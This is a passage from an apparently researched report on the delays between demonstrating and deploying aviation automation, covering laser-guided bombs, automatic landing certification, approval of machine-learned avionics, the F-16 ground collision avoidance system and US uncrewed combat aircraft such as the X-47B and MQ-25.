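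### Doctrine or supporting equipment

Watts argues that the delay was caused mainly by the beliefs of the Air Force's fighter pilots, which shaped its doctrine. A pilot's standing in the squadron depended heavily on skill at dive-bombing, and laser guidance made that skill less valuable.

Air Force leaders also had evidence that seemed to favor unguided bombs. The F-16's bombing computer did so well in peacetime competitions that many of them thought it was nearly as effective as laser guidance, and cheaper. But its error grew with distance. In Watts's example, a bomb that would miss by 25 feet when released at 3,500 feet would miss by 127 feet from 18,000 feet. Pilots over Iraq in 1991 often released bombs from about that height to stay above anti-aircraft guns. The competitions had tested the computer at lower heights, without enemy fire.

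The history of JDAM also supports Watts. The Air Force successfully dropped a bomb guided by motion sensors alone in early 1989, but neither it nor the Navy turned the project into a weapons program until after the Gulf War. They had some technical reason to hesitate, since these bombs had an expected CEP of about 30 meters, which GPS later cut to 13. Even so, an air force worried about European cloud had a strong reason to develop them.

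Watts also records that the same pilots stuck with the Sparrow, a guided air-to-air missile, although fewer than 10 percent of the 600 or so fired in Vietnam shot down an aircraft. This complicates the theory. The pilots had no unguided weapon that could hit a bomber at night or in cloud. Whether fighter pilots accepted guidance evidently depended on whether the older method seemed good enough for the job.

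The 1991 war is the best test of the two explanations because the officers who planned the air campaign wanted to rely mainly on guided weapons. Most of their aircraft had no designator, so guided weapons' share did not rise above 8 percent. The war convinced the Air Force as a whole, but the share still took another eight years to reach 35 percent and about ten to pass half. The Navy was slower to commit. Early in the Afghan war, about half the laser-guided bombs its crews dropped on air defense targets missed, partly because the crews had trained little with them and partly because their designators were unreliable.

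Supporting equipment therefore explains most of the last ten years of the delay. For the 19 years between Thanh Hoa and the Gulf War, the two causes are hard to separate, because the Air Force had few designators partly by choice. If it had been keener on laser-guided bombs, it could have bought many more designator pods by the mid-1980s, but cloud would still have limited the bombs' use until satellite guidance was ready.

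## Automatic landing in airliners

A British test aircraft demonstrated an automatic landing in July 1950. An autopilot first landed an airliner with passengers aboard 15 years later, and it was 22 years after the demonstration that an airline's Tridents had approval for automatic landings in very low visibility. Widespread use, defined here as automatic landing equipment being standard on most large new airliners, came in the 1980s and 1990s.

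The US Air Force could improve its laser-guided bombs by using them in a war, but airlines could not experiment with automatic landing on passengers in fog. Regulators therefore wanted evidence that it was safe before airlines used it. Certification, the formal approval based on that evidence, did much to determine how quickly automatic landing was introduced from the early 1960s to the mid-1970s.

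### From test landings to passenger flights

According to *Fog Landings for Airliners* (The Spectator, 1963), F. W. Meredith told the Royal Aeronautical Society in 1930 that air transport in fog was "immediately practicable", though with some risk. Early in 1945, a Boeing 247 landed itself in complete darkness at an RAF airfield by following an American radio beam. The plane was slow enough to fly straight onto the ground without levelling out. Counting from that landing instead of the 1950 demonstration would add five years to every lag in this case.

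The British government then set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) to develop a system for military and civil aircraft. In *Automatic Blind Landing*, Taylor (1945) called the unit's plan a "long term attack" that would not affect the facilities available in the next few years.

Radio beams of the time could guide an aircraft down to about 200 feet, where the pilot had to see the runway or abandon the approach. For the rest of the descent, BLEU laid a mile-long cable along each side of the runway to give the aircraft its sideways position, and built a radio altimeter that could detect height differences of two feet. *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques*, by McManus, described the remaining equipment as an extension of a standard autopilot and automatic throttle. By October 1958 the unit had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings. *Blind Landing*, a 1959 paper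 by Charnley, the head of the unit, reported tests in all weathers and argued that the system landed more precisely than human pilots.

Certification caused only part of the delay up to this point. BLEU gave automatic landing a low priority until 1954, when the RAF asked for it on its nuclear bombers. Most airports also had no room for the cables, which were necessary until radio aerials improved in the early 1960s.

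The RAF accepted the system on its Vulcan bomber in 1961. British European Airways (BEA) got the equivalent approval for its Trident airliner in 1972, 11 years later. BEA had a strong reason to hurry, because fog could close its base at Heathrow for days at a time. But the Trident did not enter service until 1964, so proving the system on that aircraft can account for only the last eight of those 11 years.

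On 10 June 1965 the autopilot of a Trident arriving from Paris made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight. Waiting for proof that the system was safe also carried risks. That October a BEA Vanguard without it crashed at Heathrow through pilot error in low visibility, killing all 36 people aboard.

### Why test landings cannot prove the safety target

The British target was for the landing system to cause no more than about one fatal accident in ten million landings. Test landings alone could not show that a system met this target.

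Suppose a system fails fatally in a fraction *p* of landings, and each landing is independent of the others. The chance of *n* landings without a fatal failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p*, the upper bound, is about 3/*n*. For a bound of one in ten million, *n* has to be about 30 million.

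Even if none of BLEU's first 2,000 landings had involved a dangerous failure, they could show only that the rate of such failures was probably below one in 670. If all 117 Tridents ever built had each made four automatic landings a day, they would have needed about 175 years to reach the required 30 million. A single fatal failure in that time would have raised the requirement to about 47 million.

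The test would also reject good systems. One that exactly met the target would have a 5 percent chance of completing 30 million landings without a fatal failure, and one ten times safer would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. Any major design change would restart the count. Developers of driverless cars have the same problem when they try to prove safety from road mileage.

### Redundancy and fault analysis

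Regulators instead accepted a calculation based on failures common enough to measure. The Trident's autopilot had three channels, each of which calculated its own control commands. If one channel's commands differed from those of the other two, the other two disconnected it. The aircraft could therefore lose one channel just above the runway and still land.

Suppose each channel fails during the critical seconds of one landing in 10,000. If the failures are independent, a given pair of channels will both fail in one landing in 100 million. There are three pairs, so the system loses two channels in about three landings in 100 million, which is within the target of ten in 100 million. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers can establish the single-channel rate with 30,000 failure-free channel landings, which an aircraft with three channels provides in 10,000 landings.

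The calculation holds only if the channels fail independently. If one channel failure in a hundred came from a cause that disabled all three, such as a shared power supply, the whole system would fail about once in a million landings, ten times the target rate. The Trident's designers therefore gave the channels no common elements. Engineers also used fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could produce it. A fault tree includes only the faults that engineers think of, whereas a long enough trial would also expose faults that nobody had imagined.

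The VC10 airliner used an acceptable alternative to three channels: two systems, each with its own monitoring. Redundancy created a new problem on the Trident, whose channels at first disconnected when nothing was seriously wrong. Engineers solved this by allowing small differences between the channels.

### Approval from better to worse weather

BEA began with landings in which the pilots could see the runway. The autopilot controlled only the flare, the slight raising of the nose just before touchdown, while a pilot steered by hand and stood ready to take over. Engineers then added automatic control of the throttle. As the radio beams improved, pilots left the automatic steering on for longer, until the autopilot completed the whole landing.

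In 1965, the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted categories that defined the later steps. Category I allows a pilot to descend to 200 feet before seeing the runway, and Category II allows the pilot to go lower. Category III covers landings with little or no view of the runway, with subdivisions A to C for progressively worse visibility.

| Date | Step | Years after the 1950 demonstration |
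|---|---|---|
| 1961 | RAF accepts the system on the Vulcan bomber | 11 |
| June 1965 | First automatic touchdown on a passenger flight | 15 |
| February 1968 | Trident approved for Category II | 18 |
| December 1968 | French Caravelle becomes the first airliner approved for Category III | 18 |
| May 1972 | Trident approved for Category IIIA | 22 |
| 1975 | Trident approved for Category IIIB | 25 |

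Landings in clear weather were useful evidence of how the system would perform in fog because it followed radio signals, which fog barely affects. Early systems could not handle turbulence or gusty crosswinds, but thick fog in northwest Europe usually forms in calm air.

By 1980 Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service. Even with no fatal failures, that many landings could only show that the rate of fatal failure was below about one in 17,000, a limit some 600 times higher than the target rate. So the case for the system's safety still depended on the analysis of its channels.

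### What airports and crews had to add

An aircraft with approved equipment still needs a suitable runway. Category III landings require a more precise radio beam than ordinary approaches, and an aircraft taxiing nearby can reflect and distort the beam. Controllers therefore have to leave longer gaps between arrivals. When fog covered Heathrow in December 2006, most airlines there had automatic landing equipment, but the airport's capacity still fell from about 60 landings an hour to 30.

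Crews needed training to recognize faults in the aircraft and the ground equipment, and to know when to continue. In a typical modern system, if an autopilot channel fails high on the approach, the crew can switch to a less demanding type of landing or climb away. If it fails close to the ground, the remaining channels finish the landing.

Few airlines thought the equipment was worth its price except at Europe's foggiest airports. Low visibility in North America often came with gusty winds or blowing snow, which ruled out automatic landing anyway. When British Airways, BEA's successor, ordered the Boeing 757 to replace its Tridents, the new aircraft was initially less capable in fog than the old ones. A senior Boeing executive did not see why this mattered, because North America had only two or three runways where an airline could make full use of Category III equipment, but British Airways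 had 12 on its domestic routes alone. Cheaper electronics eventually made at least Category II automatic landing standard on most large new airliners.

Cost and demand therefore explain most of the delay after 1975, although certification slowed one cheaper alternative. In 1989 Alaska Airlines pilots began landing by hand in dense fog, using a display that projected guidance in front of their eyes. European regulators were reluctant to approve systems that combined such a display with a less reliable autopilot, because they already had a proven method.

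### Emergency landing in light aircraft

Garmin, an American avionics company, won approval much faster for a system that lands small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger presses a guarded button, or the system activates itself. It chooses an airport based on the weather, the runway and the remaining fuel, tells air traffic control what it is doing, and lands. Garmin began studying the idea in 2001, started a full program in 2010 and began flight tests in 2014. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the system on its first aircraft, the single-engine Piper M600, in 2020, six years after the flight tests began.

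Garmin had decades of airliner experience to draw on, and its system had a narrower job. The system made 329 test landings in one type of aircraft and about 300 in others before moving on to the Piper. Even if all of them had been perfect, the 3/*n* rule would have put the upper bound on the failure rate at about one in 210 landings. That rate would be unacceptable for routine flights, but a passenger with no training would probably do far worse. The system must still avoid taking control from a healthy pilot by mistake.

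A system with a narrow approval is also rarely used. The first recorded activation in a real emergency was in December 2025, when the system landed a twin-engine King Air in Colorado after detecting dangerously low cabin pressure.

### Approving machine-learned software

Engineers can now train a neural network to find a runway in camera images, which could allow automatic landing without special radio equipment on the ground. Training adjusts thousands or millions of numbers in the network, called weights, until its outputs match a set of examples. Regulators have no agreed way to approve such a network for a task where failure could destroy the aircraft.

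For conventional software, engineers write down what the system must do and divide this into detailed requirements. They trace each piece of code to a requirement, because code that matches none may do something unwanted. They then test every requirement and check whether the tests have run all the code, because code that no test has run may contain an undetected fault.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why these checks reveal little about a neural network. Much of its intended behavior comes from training examples instead of written requirements, and nobody can tell what an individual weight is for. Every input also exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage. On its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, the FAA accepts that safety assurance here "cannot rely on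 traditional aviation design assurance". AI-written proofs that code meets its specification do not solve the problem, because nobody can fully specify what a runway looks like in every possible image.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) worked through a hypothetical example for the FAA in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Three cameras feed three neural networks, which estimate the aircraft's position and angle on the runway after touchdown so that the autopilot can steer it along the center. The test network used simulated images reduced to 128 pixels. When it was trained on images from all conditions, its error score was four to six times worse at night than in the daytime conditions. A version trained only on afternoon images scored 21 times worse at night than in the afternoon.

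These results undermine both arguments that worked for the Trident. Good landings in daylight are weak evidence of how the system will land at night, because the network depends on camera images. Three networks with the same training may also make the same mistake in the dark, so engineers cannot multiply their failure rates as if they were independent. The proposed design gives a warning if all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles, but it would give no warning if they agreed on a wrong answer.

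Because engineers cannot always trace parts of a network to requirements, Paul and colleagues propose listing the ways the network could fail dangerously and designing it, or the equipment around it, to handle each one. They acknowledge that proving such a list complete is hard. Another approach is run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor watches the learned component in flight and a safer backup takes over if necessary. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) covers this method and still concludes that aviation needs new standards and certification processes for AI.

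Regulators have begun with less dangerous uses. Aviation software has assurance levels that run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down through D, where it would have minor consequences. The FAA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace have agreed on how to show that a small neural network at level D meets the rules. The network suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will exclude learned components at levels A and B at first, and will accept only networks that finish learning before they enter service.

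EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. The comment period closed in March 2026, but EASA had yet to publish its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released draft guidance on more advanced automation, including operations with no human present. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of AI applications by the end of 2025, but EASA's summary of its work for a September conference (EASA, 2026) mentions none.

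Manufacturers are also waiting for a joint American and European technical standard, which a committee has been working on since 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies responsible, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE now lists 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, which excludes the level that automatic landing requires. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, the committee had not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B.

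## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. A test team in California showed in 1998 that it worked on an F-16, but the US Air Force did not begin installing it on operational F-16s until September 2014. The Air Force approves its own aircraft, so civil certification, which slowed automatic landing, contributed little to the 16-year lag.

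The system prevents accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often after becoming disoriented or passing out in a hard turn. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) attributes 26 percent of F-16 losses and 75 percent of F-16 deaths to such crashes. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara) counts 34 such crashes in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004 that killed 24 people in total.

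### The last-moment trigger

GPS and motion sensors locate the aircraft on a stored digital map of terrain heights. The flight computer scans the map around the aircraft's path and reduces it to a profile of the highest points ahead. It also keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at that instant. When that path would touch the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other as the recovery approaches, and the pilot can cancel it. The software follows fixed rules that engineers wrote, unlike the AI that has since flown an F-16 in tests.

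The hard part was deciding when the system should take control. The Air Force had already put six warning systems on the F-16 without reducing its accident rate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and the systems often sounded so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes the flight tests that solved this problem in 1997. Pilots flew toward terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The tests showed that pilots would accept a recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up could still clear the ground. An alert pilot needs at least two seconds to respond properly to a warning, so a warning early enough to work would come too early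 for pilots to accept. Only an automatic recovery could begin within those 1.5 seconds and still clear the ground.

Earlier systems used height above the ground instead of time. A jet diving at 900 feet per second falls 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 100 feet per second falls 150 feet. A height limit that protected the pilot of the first jet would constantly interrupt the pilot of the second.

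### Nine years without a program

Engineers began developing Auto GCAS in 1984 as a safety device for an experimental F-16 used to test other technology. The first version had no terrain map and worked only in limited conditions. By 1996 the Air Force had run out of money for it, so the team found a partner in Sweden, whose air force had about twice the American rate of ground collisions.

The joint tests in 1998 consisted of 29 flights and more than 350 test maneuvers, including dives at a mountainside. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, by an Aviation Week writer who flew in the aircraft, describes the tests. On a demonstration flight, the pilot re-created several fatal accidents, and the system recovered the aircraft. The system also never intervened unnecessarily while the pilot flew through desert mountains at about 200 feet and more than 500 knots. For safety, the testers often set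 the system to keep the aircraft hundreds or thousands of feet above the real ground. The writer judged the system "about 95% ready" for production aircraft, but there was no funded program to finish it.

The remaining 5 percent took seven years once a program started in 2007. NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory made 103 test flights, and their tests included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. In 2010 they handed the work to the offices that manage each type of fighter. The F-16 office spent four more years fitting the system into the aircraft's regular software and checking that it did not interfere with missions.

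Those seven years are close to Antón's median of 7.5 years for major programs, but the program did not start until nine years after the 1998 tests. The two-year budget lead explains less than a quarter of that wait.

Koltai, Ho and colleagues offer a better explanation in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, based on surveys and interviews with 15 test pilots. Combat systems often got funding before safety systems, and many people saw Auto GCAS as only a safety system. Some people in the Air Force believed that these crashes weeded out weak pilots. The test pilots also expected older pilots, some of whom now made the decisions, to be among the slowest to trust the system.

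In May 2003 the Secretary of Defense broke the deadlock by ordering the armed services to halve their accidents. A Pentagon safety council studied how fighters could meet the target and concluded in 2005–06 that they could do so only with Auto GCAS. The council then provided $2.5 million to start the program. Supporters presented it as a way to preserve combat strength as well as lives.

Fabara reports that the Air Force expected the system to save 14 F-16s, 10 people and $530 million over the aircraft's remaining life. That is about $38 million per aircraft, or about 15 times the $2.5 million needed to start the program. The full program must have cost much more, but the Air Force could surely have found the starting money in 1999.

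A seven-year program that began in 1999 would have delivered the system in about 2006, eight years earlier than it actually arrived. At the 1992–2004 rate, about 15 people would have died in F-16 ground collisions over eight years. An earlier start would have saved fewer than 15, because many older F-16s could not use the software and the slower computers of the time might have lengthened the work.

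### Pilots' trust before and after installation

The system's engineers ranked avoiding a collision third among their design goals, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) found that the absence of false alarms was the main reason test pilots trusted the system.

Pilots also wanted final authority over their aircraft, and the test team initially let them override the system at any time. But the team found in tests that steering the wrong way for 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. It therefore blocked the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery, but kept a switch to cancel the recovery.

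Nearly two-thirds of the test pilots said they would be comfortable with a computer that did the whole job itself and informed them afterwards. These pilots were unusually well informed, and those with the least experience of the system wanted the least automation. Koltai and colleagues also heard rumors that Auto GCAS didn't work, although none of the crashed aircraft was equipped with it.

Ordinary F-16 pilots took longer to convince. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarizes surveys and interviews from 2015 to 2018. In the first year, trust was "moderate at best". Pilots knew little about the system, early errors had made them uncertain, and some units flew with it switched off. By the third year, trust was very high across the force. The surveys suggest that this change took two or three years, although Mark Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, said that pilot opinion had reversed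 completely within weeks of installation (Kamlet, 2016, *NASA collision avoidance system saves unconscious F-16 Pilot*).

Rescues did much to change pilots' minds. Lyons identifies a video of a student's rescue as the tipping point, presumably the May 2016 incident that Kamlet describes. The student passed out while pulling more than 8 g, and the F-16 dived faster than the speed of sound with its engine at full power. The instructor had lost sight of it and was calling for the student to recover when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up, leveling it off about 3,000 feet above the ground.

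Activation rates, apparently the share of pilots who had been through an automatic recovery, also rose from about 10 percent in the first year to 34 percent in the third. Survey responses fell from 142 to 77 over the same period, so part of the improvement could reflect who chose to answer.

Distrust therefore helped delay a system that most pilots could come to trust only after it entered service. Test flights had persuaded the pilots who flew them, but the others needed to see the system save pilots in regular service.

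Too much trust could also be dangerous. Three of the 15 test pilots expected the system to change how pilots fly, and one admitted being more comfortable flying lower with it. After the first year of use, *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported that the warning arrowheads could also change how pilots flew on operations.

### Older F-16s and the number of rescues

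Newer F-16s (Blocks 40 and 50) have digital flight computers and needed little more than a software update. Older F-16s, flown mainly by the Air National Guard and Air Force Reserve, had analog flight controls with no software to change, so engineers had to design a new motherboard and digital processor cards.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system was on more than 600 of the roughly 640 newer aircraft that the Air Force had planned to equip. The older aircraft were expected to begin receiving it in 2020, six years after the first installations. If widespread use means that most of the newer F-16s have the system, it came at most 22 years after the 1998 tests.

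Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in November and December 2014, just after installation began. The system made its first rescue that November. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the newest official count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014.

The number of pilots saved probably overstates the deaths avoided, since some people survived the earlier crashes. Those 34 crashes killed 24 people, so at the same rate 11 crashes would have killed about eight. But the system has already saved most of the 14 aircraft that the Air Force expected it to save over the F-16's remaining life, so the forecast that justified the program was, if anything, cautious.

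### What the F-16's success changed for the F-35

F-35s began receiving Auto GCAS in July 2019, seven years ahead of plan according to Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s* (2019). When the program office announced the faster schedule in January 2018, it described 2019 as five years early, according to SCVNews' *Knight Expedites Life Saving Jet Fighter Technology* (2018). The two figures are based on different plans, so the system's handover to the aircraft offices in 2010 is a firmer starting point. Measured from then, the F-35 took more than twice as long as the F-16 to receive the system.

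| | Newer F-16s | F-35 |
|---|---|---|
| Handover to the aircraft's program office | 2010 | 2010 |
| Planned installation | Spring 2014 | About 2024, or 2026 in later accounts |
| First installation | September 2014 | July 2019 |
| Years from handover to first installation | 4 | 9 |

The F-35 was still in development in 2010, which is a fair reason for some of the delay. Once the program office committed to the faster schedule, it needed only about 18 months. Engineers based the software on the F-16's design, and Janes (2019) reports that they had already completed feasibility studies. The office also used a new process that released upgrades in smaller steps.

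The F-16 design had been available since 2010, so its availability can't explain why the schedule suddenly moved in 2018. By then the system had saved eight pilots, and a member of the F-35 test team cited those rescues as the reason to install it immediately, according to NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command. Congressman Steve Knight had also lobbied for an earlier date, according to SCVNews. The system's earlier success seems to have helped mainly by making Auto GCAS a higher priority, although the new upgrade process makes its exact contribution hard to isolate.

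Some other fleets were slow to adopt the system after it succeeded on one aircraft. The F-22 office chose a simpler version that triggers at a preset altitude instead of scanning the terrain. Twenty-eight years after the F-16 tests, the US Navy is preparing to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

Missing equipment can also keep a system out of service despite a good record. In 2017, the Air Force Research Laboratory successfully tested a follow-on system that also prevents mid-air collisions. Aircraft using it must constantly exchange their positions, but the data link used in the tests was unsuitable for regular service. The Pentagon expected the system to save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040, but the laboratory could not move it into service without a fast, encrypted link.

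### Airliners

Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot who worked on Auto GCAS, predicted in 2018 that airliners would get a similar system before long. The two largest manufacturers disagreed, according to Aviation Today. A source at Airbus said the company had looked into the idea but was not actively pursuing it. Boeing saw no customer interest and no economic or safety benefit, and it wanted pilots to remain in full control during avoidance maneuvers. It also expected retraining pilots to be expensive. Neither company appears to have announced plans for such a system since.

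Boeing's position is more reasonable than the Air Force's delay was. Niedober and colleagues note that ground-warning systems have greatly reduced this type of accident across aviation, though they failed on the F-16. Airliners rarely maneuver hard near the ground, and a second pilot can respond if the first is unwell. An automatic system would therefore prevent fewer crashes per aircraft than it does in fighters, but airlines would still pay for certification and training.

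More than 2,500 smaller civil aircraft now have a different kind of automatic rescue, Garmin's emergency landing system, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). The system is available on more than 15 models, including twin-engine jets.

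## Uncrewed combat aircraft in the US Navy and Air Force

Auto GCAS flies a fighter for a few seconds at a time, but the US Navy and Air Force are now buying jets that software will fly for a whole mission. Each purchase followed a famous demonstration. In July 2013, the Navy's X-47B landed autonomously on an aircraft carrier. In August 2020, a computer program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights.

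The Navy signed its first production contract 13 years after the carrier landing, while the Air Force signed its first less than six years after the dogfights. Neither service has reached initial operational capability, so both deployment lags are still growing. The Navy is also buying a tanker rather than the stealthy strike aircraft it demonstrated, and the Air Force is buying drones that carry missiles for human pilots rather than dogfight alone.

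### The X-47B's carrier landings

Northrop Grumman built two X-47Bs under a 2007 contract worth $635.8 million. The aircraft was the size of a fighter and had no tail, which made it harder for radar to detect. Connor, a specialist at the National Air and Space Museum, explains in a history of the program that the Navy wanted to show that a large drone could work in the crowded routine of a carrier, and never meant to use the X-47B in operations.

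On 10 July 2013, an X-47B flew from Maryland to the USS George H.W. Bush and landed at about 145 knots, catching a cable with its tailhook and stopping in less than 350 feet. According to NAVAIR's *Unmanned X-47B makes historic landing aboard USS George H.W. Bush*, the ship's catapult then launched the aircraft, and it landed successfully a second time. On the third approach, it detected a fault in one of its navigation computers, broke off and flew to an airfield on the Virginia coast.

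The published totals leave out that approach. NAVAIR's *UCAS demo timeline* counts 16 approaches to the ship: nine touch-and-goes, five planned tests of breaking off a landing, and two landings. Aerospace America's *Was it wise or foolish for U.S. Navy to choose a refueling* reports that the aircraft succeeded in all seven of its carrier landings that year, but a count of carrier landings excludes any approach that ended elsewhere.

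Breaking off the landing was the safe response, but it depended on having an airfield nearby, which a carrier in mid-ocean may not have. Seven successes are also compatible with a failure rate as high as 35 percent, by the formula applied to automatic landing in airliners. The Navy had better evidence from its shore base, where the X-47B had made more than 160 approaches and six landings using an arresting cable.

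More tests at sea would have helped, but budget cuts and the carrier's other commitments prevented them. The program manager, Captain Jaime Engdahl, said the team "counted our available test time in minutes". On the day of the first landing, he had said the Navy had proved it could "seamlessly integrate" uncrewed systems into carrier operations. The X-47B did not operate alongside crewed aircraft on a carrier until August 2014.

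In April 2015 the X-47B became the first drone to refuel in midair, taking about 4,000 pounds of fuel from a Boeing 707 tanker. The Navy retired both X-47Bs that month, after spending nearly $1.5 billion on development. Connor points out that the program had never tested weapons or surveillance equipment. It therefore did not show whether such a drone could survive air defenses or which missions would suit it.

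### Strike, surveillance or fuel

The Pentagon's 2006 strategy review called for a long-range carrier drone that could enter heavily defended airspace and attack targets there. In June 2011 the Pentagon's requirements council approved a program to build one, the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike system (UCLASS). Eighteen months later the council changed the requirements to favor surveillance in uncontested airspace, which most observers saw as a way to save money. This shift away from the strike mission came seven months before the X-47B landed on a carrier.

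Congress, which had set a target for uncrewed strike aircraft in its fiscal year 2001 defense law, wanted to restore the original strike mission. In March 2015, Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked for a drone that could carry about 4,000 pounds of weapons into medium- to high-threat areas. By then, four companies had finished preliminary designs. In May, GAO warned that restoring the strike requirements might mean repeating the whole preliminary design stage. It also reported that disagreement over the mission had caused delays, and that the first UCLASS drone would arrive no earlier than fiscal year 2022, about two years late.

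Range was a good argument for a strike drone. China's DF-21D missile could hit a carrier from about 1,150 miles away. Without refueling, the Navy's Super Hornet could attack targets only up to about 580 miles from the ship, and the planned F-35C up to about 690 miles. The X-47B could fly about 2,400 miles, just enough to go out 1,150 miles and return. Jerry Hendrix, a retired Navy captain, wanted a successor that could go out more than 1,700 miles.

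In February 2016 the Navy cancelled UCLASS and asked for a tanker, later named the MQ-25. It expected to spend over $2 billion on the tanker through fiscal year 2021, compared with over $3 billion on UCLASS, although the UCLASS figure covered an extra year.

Critics quoted by Aerospace America thought this wasted a successful demonstration. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, called it "pretty soft logic" to add a new aircraft just to relieve the Super Hornets of refueling other jets. Gary Roughead, a former head of the Navy, wanted long-range strike drones to be a priority. He sat on the board of Northrop Grumman, which had built the X-47B.

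The Navy replied that it could not afford the strike drone or build it with existing technology. An unnamed Pentagon official told Aerospace America that budget managers would have stopped funding the project if the Navy had insisted on a strike drone. The official added that the X-47B, a test bed with flight systems at least ten years old, could not simply become a combat aircraft. Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, wanted to put a drone with a practical role on carriers and learn from operating it.

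The Navy had the better case on the evidence available. The X-47B had shown that a drone could take off from a carrier, land on one and fly close to another aircraft, and a tanker must do all three. Stealth and weapons would have needed new demonstrations. But a tanker only partly solves the distance problem, because it can't safely follow strike aircraft into defended airspace.

### The MQ-25

The MQ-25 tanker was supposed to be the quick option, with aircraft on carriers in 2023 or 2024. Boeing won the development contract in August 2018. In 2019 it flew a company-owned prototype, which refueled three types of Navy aircraft in 2021. The first aircraft built to the Navy's final design did not fly until 25 April 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *Boeing Awarded LRIP Contract for MQ-25 Stingray*).

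The Navy approved production of the MQ-25A in May 2026 and signed the first production contract in September. Seapower's *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026) reports that the contract is worth $562 million and covers three aircraft, plus parts with long delivery times for another three. The first of these aircraft are due in 2029. The Navy plans to have 76 in all, including nine for development and testing.

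GAO's 2026 review found that the MQ-25's initial operational capability had slipped by two and a half years. Program officials blamed difficulties in building the first test aircraft, including wiring tests and vibration monitoring, and in qualifying parts. A strike by Boeing machinists from August to November 2025 delayed the test aircraft production line by an estimated seven months. These are ordinary aircraft manufacturing problems that the X-47B's landings could not have revealed. By GAO's figures, software makes up only 1.17 percent of the MQ-25's total acquisition cost.

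GAO also criticized the Navy for starting production before testing ends, since faults found later could require expensive changes to finished aircraft. Developmental testing should end in early 2028, and a decision on full-rate production would follow about two years later. The program does not plan to finish its cybersecurity tests until October 2028. Five components still have parts that manufacturers no longer make.

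Carriers also have to change to operate uncrewed aircraft. GAO lists carrier modification as one of the MQ-25's three segments, alongside the aircraft and the control station, but assessed only the other two. Operators will direct the aircraft from a control room aboard the ship, and the Navy installed the first such room on the George H.W. Bush in 2024. Carriers also need a satellite-based landing system that continuously gives the aircraft its position relative to the moving deck. Controllers normally talk to pilots by radio, so the X-47B tests required digital messages instead of speech. Because the aircraft has no pilot to follow hand signals, someone else has to steer it on deck.

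Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reports that Boeing and the Navy are preparing to test the MQ-25 on a carrier. If the aircraft reaches initial operational capability (IOC) in 2029, it will do so 16 years after the X-47B's 2013 landing and 11 years after the 2018 contract. GAO's average cycle time for completed major programs is also 11 years. There is still no date for the strike drone that seemed likely to follow the X-47B.

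### AlphaDogfight and the X-62A

DARPA organized the AlphaDogfight Trials to see how well software could learn close air combat. Eight teams had about a year to build programs that flew a simulated F-16 armed only with a gun. In the final event, in August 2020, the programs first fought one another. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an Air Force F-16 instructor wearing a virtual reality headset and won all five rounds. Heron had trained the program by reinforcement learning, in which software repeats a task many times and adjusts itself to favor the actions that led to success.

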